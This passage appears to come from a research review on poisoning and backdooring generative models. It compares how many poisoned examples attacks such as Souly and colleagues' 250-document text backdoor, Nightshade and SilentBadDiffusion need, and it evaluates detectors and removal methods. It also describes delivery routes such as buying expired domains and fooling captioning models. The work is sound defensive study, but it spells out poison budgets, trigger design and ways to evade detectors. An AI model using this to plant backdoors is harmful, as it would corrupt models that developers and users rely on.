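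With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. But their documents were longer. At the stated poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, only slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 420,000, so the comparison depends on whether poisoned data is counted in documents or tokens.

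Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. The same treatment reduced it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, these examples directly contradicted the backdoor, and a developer who didn't know about it would include such examples only by luck.

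The number of poisoned samples needed depends on the behaviour being implanted. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested whether poisoned fine-tuning examples could pass on a teacher model's misalignment. In datasets of about 30,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones had no such effect, and 750 to 3,000 had a weak effect that did not appear in every run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison changes with both model size and progress through training. The figure of 250 was therefore measured for only one behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The more general finding is that adding clean text barely changed the number needed.

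### The poison needed for an ordinary word

In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number of Nightshade samples needed for 90% success rose linearly with the number of related clean images, staying at about 2% of it.

The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the 600 million captions in LAION-Aesthetic. If the 2% rule held for a model trained on the whole set, the attacker would need

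$$0.02 \times 0.001 \times 600{,}000{,}000 = 12{,}000$$

poisoned images, far more than the roughly 100 that worked in a small update of SDXL. The figure for other words could be very different. By Shan and colleagues' count of related meanings, "alien" accounts for 0.012% of the dataset and "portrait" for 3.28%. The same rule gives about 1,400 poisoned images for "alien" and 390,000 for "portrait". The estimate for "dog" is probably too low, since it leaves out captions that mention only puppies or huskies.

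These are long extrapolations. The concepts in the original test had an average of 2,260 related clean images, and "dog" has 600,000, about 265 times as many. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, or whether its slope is the same for a larger or newer model.

The SDXL result shows how uncertain the rule is outside the setting that produced it. A random update of 100,000 images contains about 100 captions with the word "dog", so 2% would be two images. Including clean images from earlier training would raise the 2% figure to nearly 20,000 images. The number that worked lies between these two figures. Clean images from earlier training may still offer some resistance, though much less than those in the current run, or a model may need a minimum number of examples whatever their share.

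A determined group could make even 12,000 poisoned images, though getting a developer to collect them all would be harder. Shan and colleagues needed 94 seconds to make each image on a single graphics processor, so the whole batch would take about 13 days.

### Why a rare trigger may be different

The likely reason for the difference between the two results is competition from clean examples. This is an inference, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of attack in the same model. Suppose a training set has $N$ examples, a fraction $f$ of the clean ones contain the trigger or target word, and the attacker adds $m$ poisoned ones. When $m$ is small compared with $N$, the poison's share of the examples with that word is about

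$$s = \frac{m}{m+fN}$$

For an ordinary word, $fN$ grows with the dataset, so $m$ must also grow to keep $s$ the same. A made-up trigger has $f$ close to zero, so $s$ is close to 1 at any dataset size. The attacker then needs only enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the association, and that number may change little with the amount of clean data.

One of Hu and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the command ran on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, but on only 10.5% when it was the rare string. However, such file paths are probably rare in web text too. The path was also part of the user's request, whereas the rare string appeared in material next to it. A trigger therefore has to be both rare in the clean data and hard for the model to ignore.

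If the inference is right, a larger dataset protects ordinary words from a lone attacker, but not from poisoning that grows in proportion to the web. If 2% of all new dog pictures came from people who use Nightshade, the proportion would be the same however many pictures a developer collected. A larger dataset would offer almost no protection against a backdoor with an invented trigger word.

A larger model doesn't seem to protect against poisoning either, at least for text. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of data, and the attack's success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% for the smallest to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. For image generators, the closest evidence is that SilentBadDiffusion works better on later versions of Stable Diffusion, but those versions differ in training, not size.

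### Image experiments with a fixed amount of poison

Nobody seems to have repeated Souly and colleagues' experiment on an image or video generator by training models from scratch on increasingly large datasets with a fixed number of poisoned examples. The nearest equivalent is the SilentBadDiffusion test in which Wang and colleagues kept the poison fixed and added clean data. They also kept the clean data fixed at 10,000 images and reduced the number of poisoned ones. The table lists both tests by poisoning rate.

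| Poisoned images (average) | Clean images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

Success correlates closely with the poisoning rate and hardly at all with the number of poisoned images. At a rate of about 0.4%, 118 poisoned images worked only slightly better than 36. This is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for text, even though the trigger here is a combination of phrases that ordinary captions are unlikely to contain.

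Part of the decline may come from the attack's design, which requires the model to reproduce about five elements of a picture at once. If each element succeeded or failed independently, a fall in the success rate per element from 76% to 41% would reduce the overall rate from 25% to 1%. The phrases also consist of ordinary words, which appear in clean examples that may compete with the poisoned ones. Even without that competition, a larger dataset could weaken the attack if training lasts for a fixed number of steps, because the model would see each poisoned picture less often.

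By contrast, the hidden biases that Naseh and colleagues planted survived at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, with 400 poisoned images in a set of 200,000. The trigger was a pair of words that rarely occur together, and the target was a simple feature the model could already draw.

Models that match images with text don't generate anything, but they have been tested on larger datasets. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), three poisoned pairs among 3 million made 40% of the trained models misclassify a chosen picture. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, from a different source, 20% did. Five times as many poisoned pairs succeeded half as often on the larger dataset, so the number needed rose, although the paper describes that dataset as not much harder to poison. Noisier captions in the larger dataset may be responsible, since *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) also needed more poison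 there and gives this explanation. When that study enlarged a dataset at a fixed poisoning rate, success rose quickly and then levelled off, so the poisoned share was not the only thing that mattered.

For image classifiers, *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) kept the number of poisoned pictures at 12,000 while the dataset grew from about 2,000 classes to 6,000. Its attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 47.3%, and a simpler attack went from almost complete success to almost none by 4,000 classes. But each attack targeted every class, so the number of poisoned pictures per class fell from six to two. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from more clean data and how much from the harder task.

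### Comparing attacks on different kinds of model

The next table gives the number and share of poisoned samples for attacks on several kinds of model. "Data" means data-only access, and "training" means fine-tuning access. The table includes the studies above and *CleanCLIP* (2023), which tested a defence for models that match images with text. The success rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

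| Study | Kind of model | Access | Training set | Poisoned examples | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Text, from scratch | Data | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish in all runs |
| Souly and colleagues | Text, fine-tuned | Data | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | Over 80% |
| Hu and colleagues | Text agent, from scratch | Data | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% of tokens | 1.4% in 32 attempts |
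| *CleanCLIP* | Image-text matching, from scratch | Data | About 3 million pairs | 75 | 0.0025% | 95% |
| Shan and colleagues | Image, from scratch | Data | 1 million pairs | 50 | 0.005% | 70% to 80% |
| Shan and colleagues | Image, updated (SDXL) | Data | 100,000 pairs | 100 | 0.1% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues (SilentBadDiffusion) | Image, fine-tuned | Data | 60,000 pairs | 118 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Braun and colleagues (ToBAC) | Image and text tokens, fine-tuned | Data | 10,000 examples | 100 | 1% | 20% to 90% |
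| Truong and Le | Small images, fine-tuned | Training | 50,000 images | 250 | 0.5% | Over 85% |
| BadVideo | Video, fine-tuned | Training | 1,000 clips | 200 | 20% | 80% to 96% |
| BadDreamer | Driving video, fine-tuned | Data | About 30,000 clips | About 1,700 | 5% | 86% |

The shares range from 0.00016% to 20%, a factor of more than 100,000, but most of the counts are between 50 and 250. This narrow range may partly reflect what researchers choose to test, so it doesn't establish that every kind of model needs a hundred or so poisoned examples. Someone with a dataset of 1,000 clips, for example, can't test a poisoning rate of 0.0001%, because that would be less than one clip.

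For the same reason, percentages from small fine-tuning sets are a poor guide to poisoning a web-scale corpus. The 1% in Braun and colleagues' test was 100 images. In a corpus of 600 million images, the equivalent would be 6 million poisoned images if the share is what matters, but still 100 if the count is. An experiment at a single dataset size gives no reason to prefer either figure.

Repeated passes over the training data also make the figures hard to compare. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, 250 documents gave about 250 exposures to the poison. BadVideo's training made 200 passes, so 200 clips gave 40,000 exposures. With SilentBadDiffusion at a 10% poisoning rate, the first successful copy appeared after an average of 36 to 51 passes, depending on the type of target. Braun and colleagues made only five passes, so their 100 examples gave 500 exposures. A developer who trains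 on billions of images can't practically make dozens of passes, so the poison would have far fewer chances to work.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on training settings and the type of model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In Truong and Le's attack on small image generators, a poisoning rate of 0.2% gave 68% success on a standard diffusion model. On a related design, the noise conditional score network, the attack needed a rate of 25%, over a hundred times higher, for a similar result with the same dataset.

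### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether scale protects image generators from poisoning, researchers would have to train the same model from scratch on, say, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million captioned images, with the smaller sets drawn at random from the largest. Each training run would have to include the same poisoned images, spread evenly through training and used the same number of times. Training a second, larger model on the same sets would show whether model size has a separate effect.

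Each model could carry several attacks at once. One made-up word could have 100 poisoned images, another 250 and a third 500, alongside Nightshade-style attacks on ordinary words of different frequencies. Shan and colleagues found that two such attacks can coexist in one model, although the total number of attacks would have to stay well below the hundreds that make a model collapse. If competition from clean examples is the explanation, success for the made-up words should depend only on the number of poisoned images, so it should be about the same at all three dataset sizes. For ordinary words, success should depend on the ratio of poisoned to clean images of the same thing. If the made-up words also needed ten times as much poison in a dataset ten times larger, image generators would really differ from language models.

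This experiment would be expensive for a university but not for a large developer. Shan and colleagues took eight days to train their model on a million pairs using one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If the computation grows in proportion to the data, three runs at each of the three sizes would take about 64,000 processor hours. That is less than half of the 150,000 hours they give for the first version of Stable Diffusion, which cost about $600,000 to train. Training the larger model would add to this. The same design would work for video, but training from scratch on enough clips takes much more computation, so a first test would probably have to use short clips at low resolution.

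## Detecting and removing backdoors in image and video generators

Since a larger training set may not keep a backdoor out, developers need ways to find one. They can screen the data before training, test the finished model, or check each prompt as users submit it. Much of the research on image generators checks prompts, because a company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. Almost any word could be a trigger, so most methods look for a side effect of the trigger instead of the trigger itself.

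These papers repeatedly report three measures of detection. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes at the threshold its user chooses.

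### Defences that use the model's internals

The cross-attention layers produce a map for each word in the prompt, showing where that word influences the image. Normally "cat" and "sofa" have different maps. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own, probably because the trigger has to override the rest of the prompt.

T2IShield averages each word's attention map over 50 denoising steps and flags the prompt if the maps differ too little. A second version compares the maps in more detail, using their covariance and a classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. Either check takes at most 0.04 seconds on a graphics card that takes 14 seconds to generate the image.

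On Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, the simple version had a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 97.8%. On VillanDiffusion, recall was similar at 95.8%, but precision fell to 66.1%. The test set had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. If the split was also equal for each attack, the simple version wrongly flagged about 8% of clean prompts for Rickrolling and 49% for VillanDiffusion, and the covariance version reduced the VillanDiffusion rate to about 23%. Even 8% is high for a public service, because if one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, the detector would raise about 80 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

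Chew (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found that backdoors don't make the attention maps uniform when the attacker uses Textual Inversion, a technique that teaches a model a new word from a few pictures. Chew proposes changing letters or words in every prompt, which can disable a trigger without detecting it. This works less well when the trigger is a natural sentence.

A newer method changes the attention and measures how the model responds. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, call it SET. It takes a prompt and runs the first five denoising steps normally, then repeats them with the attention scores multiplied by a factor $\lambda$:

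$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the words, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the strongest. SET uses 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. For each factor, step $t$ and layer $\ell$, it computes the mean squared difference from the normal response:

$$\delta_{t,\ell,\lambda}=\text{MSE}\big(R^{\lambda}_{t,\ell},\,R^{1}_{t,\ell}\big)$$

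A small neural network $g$ turns the full list of differences, $f(x)$, into a point. The defender trains this network on 1,000 clean prompts so that their points lie close to a centre $c$, most of them within a radius $r$. SET flags a new prompt $x$ if

$$\|g(f(x))-c\|^2>r^2$$

A defender using SET doesn't need any examples of triggered prompts. Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET averaged an AUROC of 95.1% but an accuracy of only 84.8%. On IBA, the attack that uses sentence structure as a trigger, the AUROC was 92.9% and the accuracy 64.9%, where guessing would give 50%. SET's scores separated clean and triggered prompts well, but the learned radius it used as the cutoff was in the wrong place.

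SET's performance also depends heavily on its settings. With 1,000 clean prompts and five denoising steps, its average AUROC was 95.1%. This fell to 61.8% with 800 prompts and 44.5% with 1,200, and to 42.0% with three steps and 68.3% with seven. A defender who has no triggered prompts can't tell which settings work, so the headline result may be hard to reproduce on an unfamiliar model. Li and colleagues prove that clean and triggered prompts can be told apart when $\lambda$ is close to 1, but the proof assumes that the two respond differently on average, and SET uses values of $\lambda$ far from 1.

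### Recovering a trigger from the noise

A defender can also test a model before anyone has used the trigger. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, do this for triggers in the starting noise. Attacks such as BadDiffusion train the network to carry a fixed shift in the noise through the denoising steps. On ordinary noise, the network's predictions average out to about zero. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that shifts the average prediction by a fixed multiple of itself:

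$$\min_{\tau}\ \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau\,\Big\|$$

Here $M$ is the denoising network, $T$ is the noisiest step, and $\lambda$ is now the size of the shift, which An and colleagues set to 0.5 for standard diffusion models. The search needs the model's weights but no images.

Elijah then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise and generates a batch of images. A backdoored model should produce nearly the same image each time, while a clean one tends to produce varied, poor-quality images. Elijah therefore measures how similar the images are and how noisy they look. If the defender has examples of models backdoored by some other attack, they can train a classifier on these measurements. Otherwise, the defender sets a threshold that wrongly flags a chosen share of clean models, such as 5%.

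An and colleagues tested 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with three attacks, and reported close to 100% detection accuracy. TERD, a 2024 method that also recovers the trigger, can check both models and individual inputs. It had perfect precision and recall against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff in a comparison in *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

These are the best results in the field, but they address the least pressing threat, since an outsider can rarely control the starting noise. TERD works only on models that take no prompt. Elijah's search doesn't apply to trigger words, because it recovers a shift in the starting noise, which trigger words don't cause.

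### Defences without access to the weights

A company may refuse to share its weights with an outside auditor but agree to share a log of what the model computed. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, designed a detector for this case. It takes the noise predictions $\hat\epsilon_t$ that the model makes while generating a picture from prompt $c$, and compares each with the next:

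$$D_t(c)=\text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

Normally these differences are small and predictable. A trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target, which makes the predictions jump at some steps. To learn what is normal, the auditor runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the difference at each step. The limit is

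$$b_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t,\qquad k_t=2.5+3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest standard deviations among the steps checked. The detector flags the prompt if the difference exceeds the limit at any of the noisiest 30 or so of the 50 steps.

The multiplier $k_t$ varies because checking many steps produces more false alarms than checking one. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations would flag 0.13% of clean prompts at any one step, but about 4% over 30 steps. The method therefore uses a looser limit at steps where the predictions are usually stable and a tighter one where they vary more.

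The table gives its accuracy on three generations of Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues did not test every combination.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | n/a | n/a |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 93.8% | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 91.2% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Personalization backdoor | 74.9% | 67.7% | n/a |
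| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 66.4% | n/a |

Accuracy was lower on the newer models, and these figures don't show how many of the errors were false alarms. Detection also became much worse when the user chose a guidance strength other than the baseline's. Guidance strength controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. An auditor can fix this by recording a separate baseline for each guidance strength.

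UFID detects triggers using only prompts and the pictures generated from them. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates a picture from each version, and uses an image encoder to calculate how similar the pictures are. The pictures should vary if the prompt is clean, but a trigger keeps producing the attacker's target. UFID flags the prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold set on a few clean prompts. About four variations are enough, but each requires generating another picture.

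For models that take noise instead of a prompt, UFID adds a little extra noise. Against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, its precision and recall averaged 92% to 94%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they averaged 82% to 85% over several attacks and were lowest for the personalization backdoor, at 72% to 77%. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works less well when the attacker's targets are as varied as ordinary pictures. A backdoor that adds a small patch or logo poses a similar problem, because the rest of the picture still changes with the prompt.

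### The same detectors in different tests

Li and colleagues tested SET and several older detectors on five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the older detectors, from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tracks how attention changes during denoising instead of averaging it. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
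|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, covariance version | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, stronger version | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| UFID | 37.4% | 99.9% | 28.7% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |

An AUROC of 5.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, means that T2IShield almost always scored IBA's triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. The attack changes the attention maps, but in the opposite direction from the one T2IShield tests for. A defender who knew this could reverse the test, but the reversed test would miss Rickrolling.

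Results for the same detector also vary widely between papers. For the covariance version of T2IShield on BadT2I, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.8%, while *Backdoor Sentinel* reports 51.4% for one trigger and 57.8% for another. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts from the same dataset, so the difference probably comes from details of the attack or how each group set up the detector. Guan and colleagues found an AUROC of 87% to 91% for UFID on Rickrolling, far above the 37.4% in the table. Both newer papers rank their own detector first, and an independent comparison with fixed attacks would be more informative than either.

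### Screening training data

Data screening could stop a backdoor before any model learns it. LightShed screens for the pixel changes made by particular tools. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to find poisoned examples without knowing the attack. The idea is that these examples have to push the model in the same direction to have an effect, so they should share some pattern even if each image and its caption look normal together.

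TraceGuard uses existing image and text encoders to compute six features for each example. Some compare the example with its neighbours, for instance by checking whether similar pictures have similar captions. Others measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, and whether deleting it makes the caption more like those of similar pictures. TraceGuard ranks all the examples in several ways, looks for examples near the top of more than one ranking, and uses how much the rankings agree to decide how many to remove.

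In tests of 19 attack set-ups, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. None of the tests involved an image generator. The attacked models were mainly ones that match images with text or write text about images. Generators train on the same kind of data, so the method might work for them too, but its text features would be little help against attacks that leave captions unchanged, such as the silent logos.

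Removing most of the poisoned examples doesn't always stop an attack. For ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of them, yet the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poisoned examples it had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of them left 1.6%. One would expect this if an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples and the attacker has supplied more than enough.

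TraceGuard can also miss all of the poison. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for one attack, BadCLIP++, and TraceGuard found none of the poison at the four rates below 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. A low rate can't be the whole explanation, because TraceGuard found all of the poison in the main test of the same attack, where the rate was only about 0.3%, judging by the removal figures. The outcome seems to depend on what else is in the dataset. The failures matter for web-scale training, where any realistic poisoning rate would be far below 5%.

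Even when datasets contained no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from those with a single source and 20% from one with mixed sources. At those rates, it would discard between 30 million and 120 million of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million images. A developer might accept this if plenty of data remained, but the discarded images could be mainly of unusual subjects.

### Removing a backdoor

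The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean data so that it stops responding to the trigger, but this often fails. An and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did not remove noise-triggered backdoors, and the backdoors in BadVideo and SemBD also mostly survived it. More aggressive fine-tuning worked against GhostSplat but damaged the world models that Riaño and colleagues tested.

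A defender who knows the trigger can use more precise methods. For noise triggers, Elijah trains the network to respond to noise containing the trigger as it does to plain noise, using a frozen copy of the model to preserve its ordinary behaviour. This reduced the backdoor's effect to almost nothing. The training needs no real data, since it can use images generated by the model itself, which worked about as well as a tenth of the real clean data.

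To remove a backdoor triggered by a word in the prompt, T2IShield first locates the word. It splits a flagged prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half whose picture resembles the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one token remains, or dismisses the alarm as false if neither half matches. An editing method then makes the model treat that token as blank. Refact, which edits the text encoder, lowered the average attack success rate on 16 triggers from 97% to 1%. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, lowered it to 20%, but the pictures looked no more like a clean model's than they had before the edit.

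Unlearning and distillation retrain a model to change how it responds to a known trigger. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, the SAU method compares the attention patterns of clean and triggered prompts and unlearns the difference. SKD-CAG uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is the backdoored model given a clean prompt, and the student is the same model given the prompt with the trigger added, so the student learns to ignore the trigger. Both methods depend on identifying the trigger correctly. Unlearning can also erase useful behavior. If an attacker has made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra, unlearning the link to the zebra doesn't teach the model to draw the dog again.

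*Backdoor Sentinel* avoids this by using a second model as a reference. A language model writes 100 longer versions of one flagged prompt, keeping the original wording so that the trigger stays in. The reference model then generates an image for each version, and the defender fine-tunes the backdoored model towards those images, but only at the denoising steps where the detector found jumps. This takes about three minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The table shows the attack success rate before and after each kind of repair on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

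| Attack | Before repair | Refact | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Personalization backdoor | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 2% |

Refact worked well only on the single token. UCE stopped three of the attacks but badly damaged ordinary pictures in two of those cases. Against EvilEdit, UCE raised the FID on clean prompts from 36 to 112 (lower is better).

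Wang and colleagues' repair lowered image quality on clean prompts for three of the four attacks, raising FID by 11% to 22%. They report only mild damage, and the average FID did stay about the same, at 42.4 compared with 42.9 before, but only because the repair improved the model that the personalization backdoor had already damaged. The repair needs at least one prompt that the detector has caught, so it can't remove a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. It also needs a reference model that is free of the same backdoor.

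### Other triggers and newer architectures

Each of these defences depends on where the trigger is and how the model works. Checking the starting noise won't reveal a trigger word in the prompt, and a sequence of camera movements can't be found by a prompt check. For this reason, T2IShield and UFID missed many of the inputs that activated BadAction. Models that generate image tokens make no noise predictions to log, and the defence that worked against ToBAC was two-way training.

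Newer diffusion models are also harder to check for backdoors. T2IShield and SET read the cross-attention layers of a U-Net, which transformer-based models such as *Lens* don't have. Adapting these detectors would require choosing which part of the transformer's attention to measure and collecting new baselines. NaviT2I, which measures how each word changes neuron activity in the first denoising step, was 74% to 91% accurate against BadT2I on older models but only 51% accurate on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is no better than guessing. *Backdoor Sentinel* reached 81% on that model after its developers replaced the noise predictions with changes in the latent. Its tests used at least 20 denoising steps, and a fast generator that takes four would leave only three differences to check.

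Backdoors in text models are hard to detect for some of the same reasons. Many defences for classifiers search for a pattern that flips the predicted label, but neither chatbots nor image generators predict such labels. UFID's idea carries over to text, since a defender can vary a question and check whether part of the answer stays suspiciously constant. Text is also easier to search. Li and colleagues mention earlier work that exposed triggers in poisoned text by counting repeated phrases, a method with no simple equivalent for a visual style. But methods that rely on a series of noise predictions can't be used on ordinary language models, which don't produce them.

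An attacker who knows which signal a defence measures can also try to train a backdoor that produces less of it. In some of these studies, hiding the signal made the pictures worse or weakened the attack, but this doesn't always happen. Against one adapted attack, the share of poisoned data that TraceGuard found fell from 100% to 13%, while the attack was on average no weaker than the original.

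## How poisoned data or models could reach users

Most experiments so far have started with the poisoned data or model already in place. Outside a laboratory, an attacker first has to get poisoned images into a developer's training data or persuade people to use a tampered model.

### Buying expired web addresses

Many public image datasets contain only the pictures' web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures from the original sites. But web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired domain can put any picture at the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who later download from it see different pictures.

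At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $60 a year to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release in 2022, because its makers had taken almost a year to collect it and some domains had already lapsed. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned an error message instead of a picture, so it did not poison any of these downloads.

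The researchers then simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset), all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as explicit more than 90% of the time.

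The first test attacked a model used as a classifier, and the second attacked a filter that checks a generator's output. Neither attacked an image generator itself. A generator would probably be harder to poison by buying domains, because the attacker would control the pictures but not the captions. The attacker couldn't plant an invented trigger word, for example, because no existing caption would contain it.

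Ordinary words are hard to poison for a different reason. If the 40,000 captions on $60 worth of domains were typical, only about 40 would contain the word "dog". The whole dataset would have about 400,000 such captions, so an attacker who had to poison 2% of them, as in Nightshade's original test, would need 8,000 pictures. This estimate is rough, and an attacker can choose domains by their captions. A name that appears mainly on one abandoned site would be a good target, though few people would ever type it into a prompt.

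### Integrity checks

A dataset's publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by recording each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. People who download the dataset then discard any picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

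LAION (2024), the non-profit behind these datasets, says it computed its hashes in March 2023 in response to that study, and that they stop unknown images from entering a training set assembled from Re-LAION-5B, the current version. That is true only for people who run the check, and they have a reason to skip it, because it also rejects pictures that a site has merely resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million pictures in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available pictures, nearly all of them probably harmless.

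Three large datasets that came out after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, still described split-view poisoning as a viable threat. It recommends that hashes be checked and that publishers regularly re-download their own datasets to look for changes. Neither measure helps if a picture was already poisoned when the publisher first found it, which is how Nightshade images would enter a dataset.

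Video datasets also come as links, but they are less exposed to expired domains. LAION built its video collection, LAION-BVD, from 1.3 billion links to YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion, and downloaded about 80 million of the videos. Its *Dataset Versions* page also offers the links without the videos. An attacker can't rely on YouTube's domain expiring, so the $60 version of the attack doesn't work here. But anyone can upload a poisoned video before the next collection, and on some platforms an uploader may be able to change the video behind an existing link. Exact hashes would probably work even less well than for pictures, because platforms often re-encode videos.

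### Fooling the captioning model

Swapping pictures achieves little if the developer also has a model write new captions, since these will match the new pictures. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators released from 2022 to 2024. Information about captions was public for ten of them, and all of those from DALL-E 3 onwards used captions written by a model. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, while the other developers used public ones, which an attacker can download and study.

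This gives attackers a new way to create a mismatch between a picture and its caption. Wu and colleagues slightly changed a picture's pixels so that the captioning model misdescribed it, an attack they call adversarial mislabelling poison (AMP). In one example, a picture of a statue gets a caption about a cat. The picture still looks like a statue to people, and the generator learns to link that image with the cat caption, so the developer's own captioning model has produced dirty-label poison.

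AMP uses nearly the same calculation as Nightshade, but it has to cause errors in the captioning model instead of the generator's image encoder. A wrong caption can then corrupt the training of any generator that uses it.

Wu and colleagues tested AMP on three public captioning models. On pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, the models produced the wrong caption the researchers had chosen 71% to 73% of the time. On a set of detailed photographs, the rate was 89% to 93%, probably because a busy picture has more places to hide the changes.

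They then fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 captioned pictures, including 125 poisoned ones for each of 25 concepts. The poisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the requested concept 95% of the time, SDXL 94% and FLUX 99%. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 9% of the time, and one fine-tuned with 25 poisoned pictures per concept failed 58% of the time.

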